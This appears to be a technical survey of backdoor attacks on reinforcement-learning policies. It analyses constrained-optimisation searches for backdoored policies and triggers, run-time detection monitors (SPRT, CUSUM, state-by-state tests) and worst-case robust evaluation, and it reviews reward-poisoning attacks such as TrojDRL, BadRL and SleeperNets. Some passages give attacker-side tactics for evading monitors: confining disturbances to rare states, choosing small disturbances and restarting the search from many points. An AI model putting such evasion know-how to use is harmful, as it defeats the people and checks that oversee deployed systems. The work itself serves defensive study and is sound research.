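Gradient methods can get stuck when there are two sets of dynamics. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a small system in which one set of dynamics determines the objective and another determines the constraint. At a certain bad policy, changing the action improves the objective but worsens the constraint, and the two gradients add up to the same value for every action. Since the action probabilities in a state must add up to 1, a method that follows this sum leaves the policy unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the bad policy's weighted cost is at least 1.69 higher than the best policy's.

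The switching rule never adds the two gradients, but this may not be enough to avoid the trap. Kitamura and colleagues tried to avoid it in a similar way, by working only on whichever of the objective and the constraint was further behind its target. They published a proof that this leads to a near-optimal policy, but have since withdrawn that result in an erratum.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample, which has three states, two actions and two sets of dynamics. A policy's score is its cost under the worse set of dynamics. Always taking one action has a cost of 0.1, and always taking the other has a cost of 0.505, yet every small change to the worse policy raises its cost. If gradient descent with a small step length η starts from that policy, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η. The paper also proves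 that finding an approximately optimal policy for a finite list of dynamics can be NP-hard even with exact gradients, so better sampling would not remove the difficulty.

An attacker with a fixed trigger faces a problem of the same form. The attacker needs a policy that reaches a target for V₁ while keeping V₀ above the floor. Such a policy exists if and only if the larger of the two shortfalls can be zero, and the two shortfalls arise under different dynamics.

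The 2026 counterexample does not show that real backdoor searches usually get stuck. Its dynamics are deterministic, so wherever the two sets of dynamics differ, they differ by a probability of 1. A trigger with d = 0.05 is far weaker. Kitamura and colleagues also show that gradient descent works if each policy has a unique worst set of dynamics, but that condition is unlikely to help the attacker, because a search that settles at the floor does so where both shortfalls matter.

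### A convergence proof for a slower method

Wei and colleagues take their algorithm from *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024). A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff does when only that player changes policy. The simplest example is a game in which all players receive the same payoff, as the backdoor policy and its trigger do.

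Jordan and colleagues do not apply the switching rule directly to the whole problem. Their method has an outer loop of proximal steps, which penalise distance from the current policies. Writing Φ for the potential (here a cost to minimise), C for the expected cost that the constraint limits and πₜ for the players' current policies, each step solves

minimise Φ(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖² / 2η
subject to C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖² / 2η ≤ limit − margin

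If η is small enough, the penalty makes both functions convex, each with a single minimum. An inner loop then uses the switching rule to find the solution, and the outer loop starts again from there. The method therefore applies the switching rule only to problems where the rule's convergence is well understood.

The proof shows that at least one round of the outer loop produces an approximate constrained equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy while respecting the constraint. Halving that amount multiplies the bound on iterations by 16 when the gradients are exact, and the bound on samples by about 128 when the players estimate gradients from samples.

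Jordan and colleagues also need two conditions. The players must start strictly within the constraint, and every proximal problem must leave some minimum margin within its constraint. A backdoor attacker with ε > 0 can easily meet the starting condition, because V₀ depends on one policy under one set of dynamics, and ordinary training produces a policy comfortably above the floor. With ε = 0 the condition is impossible to meet, because the floor is then the best achievable value and no policy can exceed it.

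The guarantee does not apply to the plain rule that Wei and colleagues use. Their algorithm has no distance penalty or safety margin, so it applies the switching rule to the original problem with all its local optima. It also adjusts softmax scores, while Jordan and colleagues adjust the probabilities directly.

Restoring the outer loop would not fully repair this. The last part of the proof relies on what happens when only one player may change its policy. In the game that Jordan and colleagues study, all players see the same state, and each one then faces an ordinary constrained MDP. In such a problem, a policy that no small change improves is also the best response overall.

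Gradient steps on the backdoor policy may stop at a point where no small change helps the attacker, even though a large one could. Even with the trigger fixed, the policy must both score well in testing and serve the attacker under different dynamics, which is again the NP-hard shared-policy problem. The trigger avoids this difficulty if its memory includes the current state.

A version with proximal steps might still reach a KKT point, where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order. Boob, Deng and Lan (2019), in *Stochastic First-order Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization*, explain that methods for such problems are designed to find KKT points because even local optima are too hard to compute in general. Wei and colleagues describe their algorithm as computing a locally optimal attack, which is a fair description of its aim, although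 no theorem guarantees that the plain rule finds one.

### Why an equilibrium can be a poor attack

Even a true equilibrium can be much weaker than the best attack. Suppose the robot has two risky routes as well as the safe one. Route A gives a reward of 12 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Route B gives 14.2 with probability 0.9 and −29.8 otherwise. Both have an expected reward of 9.8 in testing, so with ε = 0.02 the attacker may supply a policy that takes either. The menu has two items. One raises the chance of failure on route A from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other does the same for route B. The robot's value under each combination is as follows.

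| | Trigger disturbs A | Trigger disturbs B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy takes A | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Policy takes B | 9.8 | 1.0 |

The attacker does the most damage by sending the robot along route B and disturbing that route. If the search instead arrives at route A with a disturbance on A, changing only the policy or only the trigger makes the attack useless. That pair is therefore an equilibrium, although it does about half the damage of the best pair.

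The attack that gradient steps find depends on the starting point. Suppose the policy takes route B with some probability and the trigger disturbs B with some probability, and each chooses A otherwise. If both probabilities start below one third, gradient steps push them to zero, which gives the weaker attack. If both start at one half, the steps lead to the stronger one. Jordan and colleagues use the fact that a policy and trigger with the best possible potential always form an equilibrium. The table shows that an equilibrium doesn't always have the best possible potential.

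An attacker should therefore run the search from many starting points and keep the best result. Readers should treat the damage found by a single search as a minimum.

### A random system with five states

Wei and colleagues first tried their method on the randomly generated five-state test case. They set d to 0.05 and drew the trigger's three options at random within that bound. They report a best achievable value of 92 for the victim. With ε = 0.05, they put the floor at 86.74, which corresponds to an optimum of about 91.3 rather than 92.

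In the main test, the attacker's reward competes with the victim's. The attacker's total was 47 under a policy computed by ordinary planning and 54.20 after 1,000 iterations of the search, an increase of about 15%. With ε raised to 0.1, it reached 58 after 4,000 iterations. The theory predicts that a larger ε allows the attacker more reward, because every policy that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one.

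The trigger's contribution is unclear because Wei and colleagues do not state whether it was on when they measured the 47. If it was on, the rise to 54.20 reflects what the attacker gained by designing the policy. If it was off, the rise combines the effects of the policy and the trigger, which cannot be separated because there is no result for the backdoor policy without its trigger.

As a rough calculation, suppose the attacker gains every point the victim loses. A policy that lowers the victim's value from 92 to the floor of 86.74 then gives the attacker 5.26 points without any trigger. If the 47 was also measured without a trigger, this accounts for almost three quarters of the 7.20-point rise. With ε = 0.1, the policy alone could give the attacker 9.2 of the 11 points. The main finding would then be that when a policy may give up 5% or 10% of the victim's value, the attacker can gain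 some of what the victim loses. This is true whenever interests compete and requires no backdoor.

The design also makes a strong trigger unlikely. There are five possible next states, and a disturbance can change the probability of each by at most 0.05, so it can shift at most a tenth of the total probability at any step. The trigger could only choose from a menu of three disturbances, which were drawn at random rather than selected to be harmful.

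Wei and colleagues also gave the attacker a reward that does not compete with the victim's. With ε = 0.05, the attacker's total reached 81, while the policy's value in testing stayed close to the optimum because the attacker had no reason to use the slack that ε allowed. This case is more worrying for anyone who tests policies by their score. But 81 cannot be compared with 54.20 or 58, since the rewards differ. There is also no figure for what this attacker would earn from an honest policy, so the attack may have added little to its total.

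### A robot on a six-by-six grid

The later experiment, with the robot on the six-by-six grid, has a better baseline, which is the robot's value under the trigger when the supplied policy had to be optimal. That value was 7.67, compared with 1.27 when ε = 0.2. In both cases the attacker wants to minimise the robot's value.

Wei and colleagues do not give the grid's best achievable value, but their other figures imply that it is between 13.49 and 16.86. The lower limit is the backdoor policy's score in testing. The upper limit is 13.49/0.8, because that policy met a requirement to score at least 80% of the best value. An attacker who wants the robot to fail will usually let the score drop as far as the requirement allows, so the true figure is probably near the top of this range.

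| | Trigger off | Trigger on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy (ε = 0) | 13.49 to 16.86 | 7.67 |
| Backdoor policy (ε = 0.2) | 13.49 | 1.27 |

An optimal policy therefore loses between 5.82 and 9.19 points from the trigger alone. The slack lets the attacker remove another 6.40 points, which is between 41% and 52% of the total drop from the optimum to 1.27. Using the slack lowers the backdoor policy's result in testing by at most 3.37 points.

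The top row may already reflect some of the attacker's influence. Grids often have several equally short paths, so there can be many optimal policies, and an attacker limited to ε = 0 can still pick the one most vulnerable to the trigger. An honest engineer might pick one that scores better than 7.67 under the trigger. In that case, the attacker's choice of policy would account for a larger share of the damage than it appears to in the table.

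It is also unclear how the search handled ε = 0. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it always scores slightly below the optimum unless all the actions are equally good. If the attacker applied the switching rule exactly, every round would be a repair round and the trigger would never change from its starting point. To train the trigger, the search must allow some tolerance, rely on noise in the estimate of V₀ or use a separate procedure. If the trigger received less training than it did with ε = 0.2, then 7.67 understates the harm to an optimal policy, and the slack accounts for less of the harm than it appears to.

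Wei and colleagues set d to 0.2, but the disturbance is larger than that. The trigger raises the probability of slipping to each side by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3, so the probability of moving to the intended cell falls by 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4. If d limits the change in every transition probability, the trigger could at most raise each slip probability to 0.2 and lower the probability of the intended move to 0.6.

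The difference compounds over a path. The robot has a 33% chance of completing five intended moves in a row under the nominal dynamics, compared with 8% when each slip has probability 0.2 and 1% when it has probability 0.3. Both triggered values in the table would probably be higher under a trigger that stayed within the stated bound.

### A result that beats the minimiser

Wei and colleagues also ran the grid with a different attacker reward. This attacker earned 4.73, and the robot's value fell to −1.40, which is 2.67 points lower than the 1.27 it reached under the attacker that aimed only to minimize it.

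If both attackers worked under the same constraints, the minimiser could have used the other attacker's policy and trigger to bring the robot down to −1.40. So 1.27 would not be the worst outcome the attacker could cause on this grid, and the minimising search would have stopped at a local optimum or too early.

This conclusion holds only if both runs used the same ε, available disturbances, information for the trigger, starting conditions and victim's reward. If the other attacker had a larger ε, for example, its policy might have fallen below the minimiser's floor. Sampling error could also explain part of the gap if the values are averages over few runs.

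The attacker with its own destination may have done more damage than the minimiser because its reward gave the search clearer guidance. If the robot rarely reaches the most heavily penalised cells at first, few of the minimiser's runs show how harmful they are, while an attacker with a reward near those cells may be drawn toward them from the beginning. The attackers' different aims are a less likely explanation. An attacker with its own destination may lead the robot through penalised cells on the way, which would explain why the victim did so badly, but not why an attacker looking for exactly that damage failed to find it.

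Anyone with the code could test this by checking that the policy in the pair that produced −1.40 meets the floor, then restarting the minimising search from that pair. If the policy meets the floor, the search would include an attack at least that damaging from the first round.

The comparison would also change how much of the loss is attributed to the slack and how much to the trigger. If −1.40 is achievable with ε = 0.2, the slack lowers the robot's score by at least 9.07 points, rather than 6.40, from the 7.67 that remained with an optimal policy. But a search that missed a better attack with ε = 0.2 may also have missed one with ε = 0, in which case the trigger alone could push the score below 7.67. The grid experiment therefore does not establish the size of either effect.

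## What acceptance tests, run-time monitors and worst-case evaluation can see

Wei and colleagues rely on a near-optimal score to get the policy through validation and on a small d to hide the trigger at run time. They report no detection test, but a defender who knows the nominal dynamics can calculate how much data such a test would need.

### Acceptance tests

Take the robot that always chooses the risky route, and suppose a tester compares its average score with the 10 points that the safe route pays. A single trip scores either 12 or −10, with a standard deviation of 6.6, while the gap the tester wants to see is 0.2. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good policy and wants an 80% chance of noticing the gap, the number of trips is

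n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 6.6 / 0.2)² ≈ 6,700

At ten minutes a trip, that is more than six weeks of continuous driving. The policy that takes the risky route on half its trips needs about 13,500 trips because the gap is only 0.1, even though its scores vary less.

The average score is a poor way to tell which route the robot took. The safe route always scores exactly 10, so a single score of 12 or −10 shows that the robot took the other route. A tester who knows the nominal dynamics and can read the policy's table can calculate the policy's value of 9.8 exactly by solving a system of linear equations, without running any trips.

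None of this makes the tester reject the policy. If the optimal value is 10 and the tester tolerates a 2% shortfall, a policy worth 9.8 passes however precisely the tester measures it. A tolerance of zero would fail nearly every honestly trained policy, and the attacker could still pick the most fragile of the exactly optimal ones.

### Evidence at run time

A run-time monitor looks for the trigger instead. On the six-by-six grid, the robot nominally slips to each side with probability 0.1, and the trigger can raise this to 0.3. A slip in either direction is then three times as likely as it should be (0.6 against 0.2), and an intended move is half as likely (0.4 against 0.8). The monitor can score each slip as ln 3 = 1.10 and each intended move as ln 0.5 = −0.69. With the trigger on, the average score per step is

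0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.38

This average is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the disturbed dynamics P₁ from the nominal dynamics P₀:

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(s′) ln( P₁(s′) / P₀(s′) )

It measures, in nats, how fast evidence for the trigger accumulates, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, adds up the scores until the total crosses one of two thresholds. For error rates of 1% in each direction, the monitor declares a trigger at ln 99 = 4.6 and nominal dynamics at −4.6. If the trigger is on, the test takes about 4.5/D steps on average, or 12 for the grid.

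| Slip probability to each side | Probability of the intended move | Largest change in any probability | Nats per step | Steps to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.007 | about 600 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.382 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 21 |

The last row shows the other available disturbance, which prevents all slips. Under the nominal dynamics, the robot has a less than 1% chance of making 21 moves in a row without slipping.

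The grid trigger used in the experiment exceeds its stated bound of d = 0.2, which makes it much easier to detect than that bound implies. In the table, a monitor needs 12 steps to detect it, but would need 43 at a slip probability of 0.2, the highest that the bound allows.

So the claim about limited data depends heavily on the size of the disturbance. A defender who sees only a hundred steps will probably miss the trigger when d = 0.05, but a few dozen steps are plenty to detect it with the disturbance used on the grid.

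### When the attacker chooses the moment

Wald's test assumes that the trigger is on or off from the start, but an attacker can wait months before turning it on. A monitor can handle this with the CUSUM rule, which adds up the same scores but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The total then stays near zero during normal operation instead of falling far below it, and starts to rise as soon as the trigger comes on.

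Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use a classical result about this rule. If the defender accepts an average of one false alarm every T steps, the delay before a true alarm is about ln(T)/I for large T, where I is the average evidence per step under the attack. No other rule has a shorter delay in the limit of large T. With one false alarm per million steps, the delay is about 36 steps for a slip probability of 0.3 and about 1,900 for 0.125.

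Both rules require the disturbance to be specified in advance. Russo and Proutiere also use a generalised CUSUM, which scores the data against whichever disturbance fits it best. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a test for a fixed batch of data and an attacker whose strategy is unknown. The monitor calculates the relative entropy between the observed and nominal transitions out of each state, weights it by how often the system visited that state, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that, among tests whose false-alarm probability falls at a required exponential rate, this one makes the probability of missing an attack fall fastest, whatever stationary strategy the attacker uses.

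### Testing state by state

The weighting by state matters, because a trigger can hide from a monitor that looks only at totals. Suppose the robot makes a third of its moves beside traps. The trigger raises the slip probability to 0.3 there and sets it to 0 everywhere else. The overall slip probability is then

⅓ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0 = 0.1

which is exactly nominal, so a monitor that tracks the overall rate would never notice. A monitor that scores each cell separately and knows the pattern would collect 0.28 nats per step and need about 16 steps.

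If an attacker used the same two-to-one mixture at random, regardless of the cell, the transition probabilities would be nominal at every step, so the trigger would be both undetectable and harmless.

A trigger with memory seems to offer a way around the cell-by-cell test. In a given cell, it could use 0.3 when the robot arrived from the left and 0 when it arrived from the right. If a third of the arrivals came from the left, the cell's average would be nominal. But this doesn't help the attacker either, provided the policy itself has no memory. In the balance equation for the discounted share of time spent in each state, the transition probabilities enter only as averages over all the visits to a state. If those averages are nominal in every state, the shares are nominal too, and so is the policy's value. (The averages must give early steps more weight, as the discount factor does.)

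Any dynamics trigger that changes the value of a memoryless policy must change the average transitions out of at least one state that the policy visits. Given enough data, a monitor that tests each visited state's transitions separately can detect this change.

The system that Santi and colleagues study lacks this protection. In their model, a compromised actuator replaces the controller's actions with others, and the controller sees the states but learns its average reward only at the end. They prove that, over unlimited time, the attack escapes detection if it leaves the transition probabilities between states unchanged, and is certain to be detected otherwise. In their example, two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, but one gives a reward of 5 and the other a reward of 4. The actuator can swap them forever, and the controller cannot detect it from the states.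 A dynamics trigger in the sense of Wei and colleagues cannot lower the reward while leaving the transitions unchanged, because the reward depends on the state and the action that the policy chose.

### Rare states

Testing state by state takes longer when some states are rare. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, study how long a monitor must watch a single run to decide whether a system follows a known set of transition probabilities. A known policy and known nominal dynamics together determine such a set. Their test first rejects the run if the number of visits to any state differs from the expected number by more than half. It then tests the transitions out of each state separately.

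Apart from logarithmic factors, the required number of steps is

(1/π∗) × max( √n/δ², t_mix )

Here π∗ is the share of time the system normally spends in its rarest state, n is the number of states, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and t_mix is roughly how long the starting state affects where the system is later. Wolfer and Kontorovich also prove that the factor √n/(π∗δ²) is unavoidable in the worst case.

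On the grid, if the trigger acts in only one cell and the robot is in that cell once in every hundred steps, the factor 1/π∗ is 100, and the monitor needs about 1,200 steps to collect 12 useful observations. For a slip probability of 0.125, it needs about 60,000 steps.

The attacker can exploit this by disturbing the system only in states it rarely visits. An attack that makes a rare state common is easier to detect, because it changes the visit counts. If the undisturbed system enters a state in one run out of a thousand and the trigger sends it there every time, a single visit is a thousand times more likely with the trigger on than off.

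### Evidence that arrives too late

The harm may also occur during that visit. On the grid, a robot that never slips can cross from corner to corner in ten moves, so a trigger that takes 12 steps to detect may have put the robot in a trap before the monitor raises an alarm. If the attacker needs only one failure, the monitor is useful for investigating the failure rather than preventing it.

A monitor may detect a backdoor only just before the robot fails, as in the earlier corridor example, where the trigger swaps the probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475 for moving forward and backward. Each backward step adds ln(0.525/0.475) = 0.10 to the monitor's total, and each forward step subtracts the same amount, so the total depends only on how far the robot is behind its starting point. The total reaches 4.6 when the robot is 46 steps back, four steps before it leaves by the wrong end. A monitor set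 for error rates of 0.1% would need the robot to be 70 steps back, but the robot leaves at 50.

When data are short, no cleverer statistic will rescue the monitor. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory* applies a general limit, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, to a supervisor who watches for a deceptive agent. As *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) states it, the supervisor's false-alarm and miss probabilities must add up to at least

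½ exp(−D)

where D is the total relative entropy over the whole run. For a slip probability of 0.125 and a run of 100 steps, D is 0.74 and the two error rates must add up to at least 24%.

This limit overstates how well the monitor can do. The best test in this case is to count slips, and its two error rates add up to about 55%, compared with 100% for random guessing. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that relative entropy may be a poor measure of stealth over a finite period, though it is much easier to calculate than the best achievable error rates.

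### Trading damage against detection

Russo and Proutiere argue that a limit on the size of a disturbance, such as d, does not guarantee stealth. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.55 yields 0.005 nats of evidence per step, so a monitor needs about 900 steps to detect it. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.06 is a change of the same size, but it yields 0.059 nats per step and can be detected in 77 steps. Russo and Proutiere therefore limit the evidence rate I directly and look for the most damaging attack within that limit.

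In one attack model, the attacker replaces the policy's action with another. The victim sees the state and its own intended action, so the attack looks to it like a change in the transition probabilities. The policy is fixed in advance, so this is an ordinary disturbance, not a backdoor. A backdoor attacker, who also chooses the policy, could do at least as well.

Russo and Proutiere tried the idea on a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. One attack could change each order by a limited amount. Another could randomise but had a limit on its evidence rate. They tuned the two to do similar damage, and the CUSUM monitor took roughly three times as long to detect the second. A third attack penalised evidence but did not randomise. Depending on the penalty, its long-run evidence rate was either about 0.56 nats per step or zero, with almost nothing in between.

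The best choice also depends on the attacker's time horizon. Suppose the robot always takes the risky route and a monitor tracks how often it falls into the trap.

| Trap probability under the trigger | Points lost per trip | Trips to detect | Points lost before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 29 | 129 |
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 368 | 405 |

The weaker trigger does about three times as much total damage before the alarm. Halving a small disturbance roughly halves the damage per trip but cuts the evidence to about a quarter. An attacker who wants to cause steady damage therefore does better with a small disturbance, while one who wants a single crash does better with a large one, though the defender will find out.

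Defenders can use the same calculations to compare policies. For a given policy and amount of damage, Russo and Proutiere use a linear program to find the attack with the lowest evidence rate. A policy is risky to run if heavy damage is possible at a low rate. But the program minimises an upper bound on the evidence, so a real attack may be harder to detect than calculated. The bound averages the evidence from each substituted action separately, without accounting for cancellation between them. On the grid, the corresponding bound for the random two-to-one mixture would be 0.28 nats per step, although the mixture produces no evidence.

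Santi and colleagues conclude from their analysis that it may be worth giving up some reward for a policy if the policies near it are less harmful, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep close to the original policy.

### Monitors that have to learn what is normal

In practice, few defenders know the nominal transition probabilities exactly. Research from 2025 and 2026 on detecting changed dynamics mostly concerns wear, faults and shifting conditions, but the same methods could also be used to detect a trigger.

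*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) points out that detecting a change in dynamics is fairly simple when the system and the policy are both deterministic. If the policy has not changed and the system starts visiting new states, the dynamics have probably changed. This inference is unreliable when transitions are random, because an unchanged system can also reach new states. The triggers that Wei and colleagues study also evade this check, because they may use only transitions that were already possible.

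Estimating every transition probability is impractical for systems with many continuous variables. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, instead train a model to estimate the slope of the log probability of the next state, which it can learn from pairs of consecutive states. They run a CUSUM rule on differences in a score calculated from these slopes. They prove that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, and they bound the detection delay. However, the rule compares a model of transitions before the change with a model of transitions after it, and a defender rarely has samples of the attacker's trigger in effect from which to learn the second model.

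*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the case where a defender knows only a range of normal behaviours. Its example is a two-state system with unknown transition probabilities. The method keeps a separate running measure of evidence against each combination of probabilities that could count as normal, and it does not need the observations to be independent. But it may take much longer to detect a trigger that moves the system from one normal combination to another.

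*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) detects changes in an environment's dynamics using the prediction error of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment. This error rises when the dynamics change, but it also fluctuates while the system is learning, so a fixed threshold produces false alarms. The proposed detector compares the error with a sliding baseline, which absorbs gradual drift and leaves only abrupt jumps. This makes sense for ordinary learning, but the baseline could also absorb a disturbance that an attacker introduced slowly enough.

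### Probing for changes the policy does not reveal

A passive monitor cannot detect some changes. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened motor that its current task never uses. The probabilities of the robot's behaviour are the same as before, so passive observation yields no information about the weakness, however long it lasts. The weakness matters only when the robot receives a new task.

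Their method sends test signals to one motor at a time and compares each response with the one a known fault would produce. It chooses the signal that should most reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis, relative to the effort the test takes. It then estimates how much strength the motor has left and calculates a lower bound on the robot's score in each possible future task. At a 5% error level, the bound is the predicted score minus about 4.4 standard deviations. If the bound falls below a set minimum, the robot uses a designated fallback policy. The guarantee holds only if the model is well calibrated and at most one component has changed.

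*DARLING* (2026) also combines monitoring with probing. It keeps separate histories for different states and actions, schedules episodes to collect data that the current policy would not produce, and restarts learning when a test detects a change.

Probing is less useful against a trigger than against a worn part. A change that the running policy never encounters does no harm until the policy or the task changes. An attacker can also keep the trigger off until the attack, so earlier probes do not help. The defender then has to work out in advance what the trigger could do.

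### The worst case for a given policy

General formulas give little guidance on how much an attack can lower a policy's value. Russo and Proutiere prove that the loss is at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest change in the next-state distribution, where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the multiplier is 19,800. The value can't exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if the change is below about half a percent.

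Calculating the worst case for the particular policy gives a far better answer. For every state s and action a, the defender chooses a set U(s, a) of next-state probabilities that a trigger might produce, such as all those within d of the nominal ones. The robust value W is the lowest value the policy can have under any dynamics in these sets. It satisfies

W(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) W(s′) ]

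The first sum runs over actions, the second over next states, and the minimum is over all p in U(s, a). The defender starts with any guess for W, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeats until W stops changing. Nilim and El Ghaoui give this recursion in terms of costs in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and also give a version that searches for the best policy. Their fuller article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), starts from the observation that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to transition probabilities that people often estimate badly.

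The minimum is easy to find when U(s, a) is a bound on each probability. The defender moves as much probability as the bound allows from the best next states to the worst. Suppose the next states are worth 10, 5 and 0 and have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so their average value is 8.5. With d = 0.2, the defender moves 0.2 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, and the average falls to 6.5.

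No trigger that stays within the sets can push the policy's value below W. However the trigger uses memory, observations or randomness, the next-state probabilities it produces at each step lie in U(s, a), so the expected future value is at least the minimum over that set. Applying this argument at every step gives the bound. The defender can use it without knowing the trigger's memory or menu, or whether a trigger exists.

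With d = 0.2, the robust value is 10 for the safe route and 5.4 for the risky one. The gap between the routes grows from 2% in testing to 46% in robust value, and the defender has found it without observing a trigger. On the grid, the backdoor policy's robust value is at most 1.27 for any set that includes slip probabilities from 0 to 0.3, because a trigger within that set already reduced the policy's value to 1.27.

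The defender also has an easier problem than the attacker, because the attacker has already done the hard search over policies and the defender only has to find the worst dynamics for the policy supplied. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, prove that the robust value of a memoryless policy can be computed exactly in polynomial time when linear inequalities define a separate set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, as they do under the bound d. The defender can therefore find the true worst case even if the attacker settled for a poor local optimum.

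### What the worst case leaves out

The calculated minimum applies only to dynamics included in the sets. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the risky route's robust value from 5.4 to 1.0. A defender who trusted the grid's stated bound of 0.2 would leave out the dynamics that the trigger used.

Data alone cannot determine how large the sets should be. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use past observations to construct a region that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, then find the policy with the best worst case over that region. This protects against errors in estimating the nominal dynamics. The region can shrink as observations accumulate, but an attacker's ability to tamper with a motor stays the same, so the defender needs a separate estimate of that ability, based on what an attacker could physically reach.

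Uncertainty sets that treat every state and action separately can also be too pessimistic. A worn battery affects all searches alike, but the calculation may assume a worn battery in one state and a sound one in the next. The result is still a safe lower limit, but it may lead to the rejection of a policy that no real trigger could harm so badly. Linking the states would be more accurate, but *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports that evaluating even a fixed policy with linked states is strongly NP-hard in general.

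The recursion needs a value for every state, which is feasible for a grid but not for a robot that acts on camera images. A neural network can approximate W, but the guarantee is then lost because an approximation error may hide the rare state that the attacker uses. The calculation also assumes that the policy sees the true state, so it does not protect against an observation trigger.

W also does not reveal an attack that leaves the victim's reward intact. For example, the thief who cares only about one door may not delay the parcel at all. The defender could run the same recursion with the thief's reward, taking a maximum instead of a minimum, but would first have to guess what the thief wants.

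A low robust value also doesn't prove sabotage. With a nominal trap probability of 0.09, the risky route is better by 0.02 points, so a policy trained without an attacker would choose it, but its robust value for d = 0.2 is only 5.62. That policy fails the worst-case test almost as badly as the attacker's. Where an attacker might tamper with the robot, the safe route is the better choice in both cases, since taking it gives up at most 0.02 points per trip if the policy was not sabotaged.

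## Experiments that planted backdoors in neural-network policies

Policies that act on images or on dozens of sensor readings are usually neural networks, because no table can list an action for every possible input. Researchers have been planting backdoors in such networks since at least 2019. They usually tamper with something the victim uses for training, or with the finished network, rather than searching for a policy and a trigger together as the planning method does.

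Nearly all of these attacks use observation triggers, and most studies report the same few numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. The clean score is the policy's return without the trigger, usually given as a percentage of an unpoisoned policy's return. The attack success rate is the share of triggered steps or episodes in which the policy does what the attacker intended, usually taking one fixed target action.

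### Tampering with rewards and observations

TrojDRL, an attack that Kiourti and colleagues published in 2020, became a template for later experiments. The victim trains a network to play Atari video games. In a small share of training steps, the attacker adds a patch to the game image and replaces the game's reward with +1 if the network picks the attacker's target action and −1 if it picks any other. The network learns to play from the clean steps, and it learns from the poisoned ones to take the target action when the patch appears.

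In 2024, Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, looked for the steps most worth poisoning. They rate each state by how much the player would lose there by taking the target action a† instead of the best action a∗:

Q∗(s, a∗) − Q∗(s, a†)

Q∗(s, a) is the most reward a player can expect after taking action a in state s. In Breakout, for example, standing still lowers the expected reward only a little while the ball is far away, but a lot when it is about to pass the paddle. The attacker poisons only highly rated states and tunes the patch so that learning to respond to it changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game.

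Poisoning only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps made the policies take the target action in every triggered state of four games (Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders). The policies kept 94% to 100% of the clean score. In testing, the trigger appeared in fewer than 5% of states but reduced performance by 76% to 100%. The attack requires a lot of access, however, because the attacker must have a simulator of the clean game to estimate Q∗ and, in the strongest version, also overrides the player's actions during training.

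### Why a fixed reward can fail

The effect of an attacker's fixed reward depends on the other rewards the policy could earn. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) constructed decision processes in which a fixed reward, however large, cannot achieve both of the attacker's aims.

Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on the road, the discount factor is 0.99, and the target action steers it off the road for good. If the attacker gives a reward of +1 for taking the target action when the trigger appears and −1 for ignoring the trigger, obeying is worth 1 and ignoring is worth about −1 + 99 = 98, so the learner ignores the trigger.

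The attacker could raise the rewards to +100 and −100. Obeying is then worth 100 and ignoring is worth roughly nothing, so the learner obeys. But large rewards can spoil the policy's normal behaviour. For example, a delivery robot that should reach its destination quickly may learn to take detours if the trigger appears in 1% of its training steps, because each extra step then earns it 1 point on average. Similarly, in one of the counterexamples in *SleeperNets*, the learner comes to prefer a slow path to a fast one because the slow path offers more chances to collect the attacker's reward.

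### Making the target action optimal

SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the reward to the state. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

1[a = a†] − γV(s′)

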